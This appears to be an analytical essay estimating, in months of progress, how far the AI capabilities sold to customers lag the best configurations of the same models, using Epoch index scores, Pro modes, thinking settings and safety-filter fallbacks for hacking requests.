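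Llama 4 Maverick is much harder to defend on the grounds that the announced score shows what the released model could achieve with more money. Meta's LMArena score came from a customised version, and no budget would have produced that version's answers from the released weights. LMArena's voters were also choosing partly by style, which Meta had tuned. The word "Experimental" in the label was too little warning for a ranking that many developers use to choose a model.

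The settings used for benchmark scores in 2026 launch tables are usually available to someone, and the developer usually discloses them. The tables mislead mainly when people read them as a description of what a subscription provides. Adding a column with each score at the product's default setting would fix much of this at little cost. At list prices, the output from running Astra on the whole Artificial Analysis index costs about $910 at default effort, a third of the cost at max effort.

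## How large the gap is, and how long it lasts

Benchmark points are a poor unit for comparing the causes of the gap. Five points on a command-line test and 89 on browser attacks are on different scales, and a customer can't tell from either number how much she is missing. Months are easier to grasp, because a product that is three months behind can do roughly what the best model could do three months ago. OpenAI's Pro modes are between a week and two and a half months ahead of the standard versions of the same models. The hacking filter on Claude Fable 5.1 probably puts customers five months or more behind, but only in hacking.

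### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch assumes that a model of ability C should get

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates these quantities from published results, then scales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A 10-point difference should mean the same thing anywhere on the scale.

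According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That gives

months = 12 × (difference in index points) / 14,

which makes one point worth about 26 days. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same difference would amount to more than twice as many months.

The first formula also helps convert scores on a single benchmark. In data from Epoch AI, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index score of 133.6, solved 2% of the FrontierMath problems, and GPT-5, with a score of 150, solved 25%, which gives an α of about 0.17. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets, figures from McFadyen and colleagues imply that a tenfold larger budget raised the average on FrontierMath from about 53% to 65%. With that α, the gain equals about 3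 index points, or two and a half months.

A rise from 2% to 14% would also be 12 percentage points, but it would equal about 12 index points, or more than ten months. Near 0% and 100%, models of very different ability get almost the same score, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games can't be usefully converted into months.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed an older unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. If a scaffold raises a score as much as five times the training computation would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

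This unit can also be converted into months. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train the leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six. Together these amount to an 8- to 30-fold increase a year, so a gain of 5 is equivalent to between six and nine months of progress. Measuring a gain in this unit requires knowing how scores on a particular test rise with training computation, and the companies that train the leading models seldom publish enough to work that out.

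### The Pro series

Pro modes suit the index best because Epoch has scored five of them alongside their standard versions. OpenAI has said that the Pro versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 run the same model as the standard ones, and it is reasonable to assume that the other three pairs also share weights. The last column shows the number of days from the Pro version's release until any company released a model that scored at least as high without a Pro-style mode.

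| Model | Standard score | Pro score | Gap (points) | Gap (months) | Days until another model matched Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 58 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 42 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 56 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 | 1.8 | 49 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 | 2.6 | 47 (Claude Fable 5) |

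No single row is conclusive. Epoch gives a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for its Pro version, and the intervals in the other pairs also overlap. But Pro scored higher in all five pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries if the modes were equally good. The gap has also grown with each release since GPT-5, though the uncertainty is too wide to be sure of the trend. Such a trend would fit McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gain more from large budgets on some kinds of work.

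When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still holds, GPT-5.5 Pro could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as GPT-5.5 can.

Two of the waits in the last column are too short. ChatGPT subscribers had GPT-5 Pro from August 2025, two months before the release date Epoch uses, and counting from then makes the wait 103 days. Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, but Anthropic suspended it within days. Customers who didn't use it in that time had to wait until 1 July, 69 days in all.

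A customer without Pro therefore usually waits two or three months to get the same ability in a standard product, though not always from the same company. The gap remains, because a new Pro version tends to come out with the next standard one. For example, GPT-5.5 caught up with GPT-5.4 Pro on the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

Using more computation lengthens the lead, but less than proportionally. Researchers often find that each tenfold increase in the computation spent on a problem raises accuracy by about the same amount. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same pattern from a mathematical model in which an AI searches, partly at random, through skills it has learned. If a tenfold increase gives a lead of two and a half months, as on FrontierMath, a hundredfold increase gives five.

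OpenAI spent thousands of dollars per puzzle running o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1, and nearly a year passed before developers could buy a model that beat its score. That lead is longer than the rule of thumb predicts, perhaps because making many attempts helps more on ARC puzzles than on most work.

### The cost of a lower thinking setting

Epoch has also scored some models at more than one thinking setting. The scores below come from an earlier edition of the index, which covers models up to September 2025. Epoch recalculates every score as new results arrive, and o3's score rose from about 144 to 147 between the two editions. That change is as large as the biggest Pro gap, so scores are comparable only within one edition.

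| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gap (points) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off or 32,000 tokens | 138.07 | 142.50 | 4.43 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off or 32,000 tokens | 136.30 | 140.19 | 3.89 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or 64,000 tokens | 136.22 | 139.22 | 3.00 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium or high effort | 141.96 | 144.11 | 2.15 | 1.8 |
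| o3-mini, medium or high effort | 138.58 | 140.49 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| o3, medium or high effort | 144.14 | 144.25 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, medium or high effort | 150.00 | 149.63 | −0.37 | −0.3 |

Turning thinking on raises scores more than extending it does. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first 16,000 thinking tokens added 2.1 points and the next 48,000 added only 0.9. Small models gained about 2 points from high effort, while the larger o3 and GPT-5 showed no detectable gain on the index. These tests mostly date from before models worked for hours at a time, so they probably understate how much high effort helps on long tasks.

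One pair from 2026 is much further apart. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April, and GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick version that OpenAI released in May, scored 143.6. The difference is about 13 months of progress. The trend line had passed Instant's score in February 2025. It is unclear whether the two versions share weights, so this may not be a gap within one model. But it gives an idea of how much capability a person can lose by leaving a chat app on its fastest setting, at least on questions that need working out.

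### How old the fallback is

When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a hacking request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, so it was already three months old when Fable 5.1 came out in September. Opus 4.8 scores 157.7 for general ability on Epoch's index, a level that the trend line reached around 20 February. Someone whose every request set off the hacking filter would have been using a model about as capable as a leading model from more than six months earlier.

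The biology filter creates a much smaller gap because Opus 5 answers those requests, and it scores only 0.9 points below Fable 5, or less than a month of progress. When Opus 4.8 handled biology, the gap was 4.8 points, or about four months.

A model's general score is a poor guide to its hacking skill, which needs to be measured separately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that measure, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders on 7 April, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about three months ahead.

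If Opus 4.8 was exactly on the trend line when it came out on 28 May, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level about five and a half months later, in early November. Across Epoch's interval, the delay ranges from one month to eleven.

The middle figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because Mythos 5 and 5.1 are better at this work than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 may also have been below the trend. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks in a simulated environment, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%.

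The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking by the length of task that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would complete tasks a little more than twice as long after five and a half months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, so the estimate is conservative.

This part of the gap doesn't close with time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for hacking requests in most of its apps, although the underlying model has improved. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Anthropic's everyday model, Opus 5.5, now scores 67.6% without its safeguards, which is higher than Mythos 5.1, but security teams also have to apply to use its advanced hacking capabilities.

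A capability that users lack because it takes too much computing usually reaches them within months, as cheaper or better models appear. When a company restricts a capability on purpose, the restriction lasts until the company changes its policy or a competitor offers the same thing.

Anthropic has also revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce mistaken blocks and given biology users a newer fallback. It has eased the rule that shut out customers who can't let Anthropic store their data. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without this storage until Anthropic finishes a monitoring system that runs on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure.

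### Why the losses do not add up

The effects of effort, scaffolding, extra attempts and filters overlap, so they can't be added together. At low effort with ARC Prize's plain scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Raising the effort to max added 45.2 points, while keeping low effort and switching to a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features added 80.5. Adding both gains to the original score would give 143%, but Astra scored 98.6% with both changes, less than a point more than with the scaffold change alone.

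Multiplying the effects of separate restrictions also has problems. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this as an illustration in *Frontier Lag*, using published results on software repairs. They estimated that 90% of the best performance remains without reasoning, 88% with a lower-tier model, 69% without tools and 53% with a poor scaffold. Multiplying all nine of their factors would leave about 12% of the best performance.

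They warn that the factors are not independent, and the four quoted here also reflect a change of model. Still, the calculation shows how small losses can compound. Nine losses of 5% each would leave 63% of the original performance, and nine of 10% would leave 39%.

Real losses can offset or compound each other. A good scaffold can make up for low effort, as it did with Astra. But one missing feature can also make another of little use. For example, a model that can't run code gains little from extra time to debug it.

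Some causes also compete for the same resource, since a company with a fixed amount of computation for each question can spend it on longer thinking or on more attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs, they found that dividing the budget among several shorter attempts helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions and least on work such as programming, where the model builds on its own earlier steps. If a user's plan limits both thinking and attempts, lifting both limits would not give the user the full benefit of each unless the company also provided more computation.

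Filters and short context windows affect only some requests. If a filter sets a product back by five months of progress in 2% of sessions, the average loss is about three days. That average doesn't reflect what customers experience, because most lose nothing and a malware analyst loses the full five months.

### The gap for different users

The table therefore gives the largest single loss each group is likely to face and does not combine losses from different causes. The figures for general work come from the Pro and thinking-setting comparisons, and the hacking figures come from the estimate for Fable 5.1.

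| User | What is usually missing | General work | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user of a chat app | Long thinking, most of the context window, many tools | Up to about 4 months if the model answers without thinking | Fable is not included |
| Subscriber | Pro modes on cheaper plans, long agent runs | 0.2 to 2.6 months without Pro, more on the fastest setting | About 5 months or more on Fable 5.1 |
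| API customer | The developer's private scaffolds | Near zero with a Pro mode and a good scaffold | About 5 months or more on Fable 5.1 |
| Vetted partner | Restricted skills outside the approved field | Same as an API customer | Near zero if approved for security work |
| Company staff | Whatever nobody has discovered yet | Zero, by definition | Zero in unfiltered tests |

Free users also tend to get a smaller model, which is a separate loss. Epoch scores GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan for much of late 2026, at 156.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model with different weights, at 161.1. The difference equals another four months of progress.

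Some of these limits can't be measured in months. For example, a better model wouldn't help a free user whose documents don't fit in the context window. For an API customer, the size of the gap depends mostly on skill and money. A developer who discards the model's reasoning after every step can have a larger gap than a careful subscriber using Codex.

The zero for company staff applies only to models that are also on sale, and to the best configuration anyone knows of.

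### Why each figure is a minimum

A failed test rules out only the configuration tested, so testers may still find a better one. Gringras and Salahshoor trace this argument to Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which called the problem the "evals gap". They also cite 2024 work by METR, which found that on some agent tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability mattered much more than which version of the model they tested.

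That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, in which a Pro mode or more thinking adds less than a new generation does. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. METR's agents worked through many steps with tools, where the scaffold matters a lot, while many of the benchmarks in Epoch's index consist of questions that a model can answer in one go.

Academic research gives an even less complete picture of what models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Among the 12,668 they could place on Epoch's index, the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, a gap of about nine months at the current rate of progress.

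Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so the researchers often had to estimate the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months. The papers that report dates may be more careful, so the typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

Most of that distance comes from testing older or smaller models. The audit's findings about settings are more relevant to the gap within one model. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a diagnosis can't tell whether the same model would have succeeded with a search tool and more time. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they don't claim that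 it would have.

Measured gaps can also be too large. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which may inflate the best configuration's score more than the everyday one's. Noise also affects the results. GPT-5 scored slightly worse at high effort than at medium, though high effort is unlikely to have made it worse in general. The figures are minimums for what the weights could do with better methods, but any single comparison can still be too high.

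### The dispute over size

OpenAI most clearly defends the view that companies sell most of the capability they have. It uses the phrase "capability overhang" to describe customers not using abilities they have already paid for. Anthropic's latest scores also partly support this view. It ran Fable 5.2 with the safeguards on and, for most tests, at the highest effort available. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

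Even in hacking, some of the withheld skill may be less unusual than it sounds. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

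Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. It suggests the surge may be partly due to funding, since Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Curl is weak evidence about ordinary software because it is unusually well checked.

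On attacks, however, Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large improvement in turning flaws into working exploits, and that the Mythos family's abilities are not just hype. Public customers get almost none of this ability to build exploits.

McFadyen and colleagues argue more broadly that standard tests miss a growing share of what new models can do. On their hacking puzzles, every model was still improving at a budget far beyond what a subscription covers, although larger budgets barely improved results on medical questions and software repairs. Private scaffolds may widen the gap further. Google's AI co-mathematician, which only a few mathematicians can use, scored more than twice as high as its main underlying model on a set of research problems, though its much larger budget could explain part of that gain.

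Most of the disagreement is about which tasks should count. Evidence for a small gap comes mainly from general benchmarks with fairly short tasks, where Pro modes and thinking settings have been worth at most a few months of progress. The evidence for a large gap, from hacking and from problems that take a model hours or days, includes fewer measurements, and these mix several causes. A developer could settle much of the disagreement by running one current model on the same long tasks twice, first as offered in its $20 plan and then with the company's best scaffold and a published budget.
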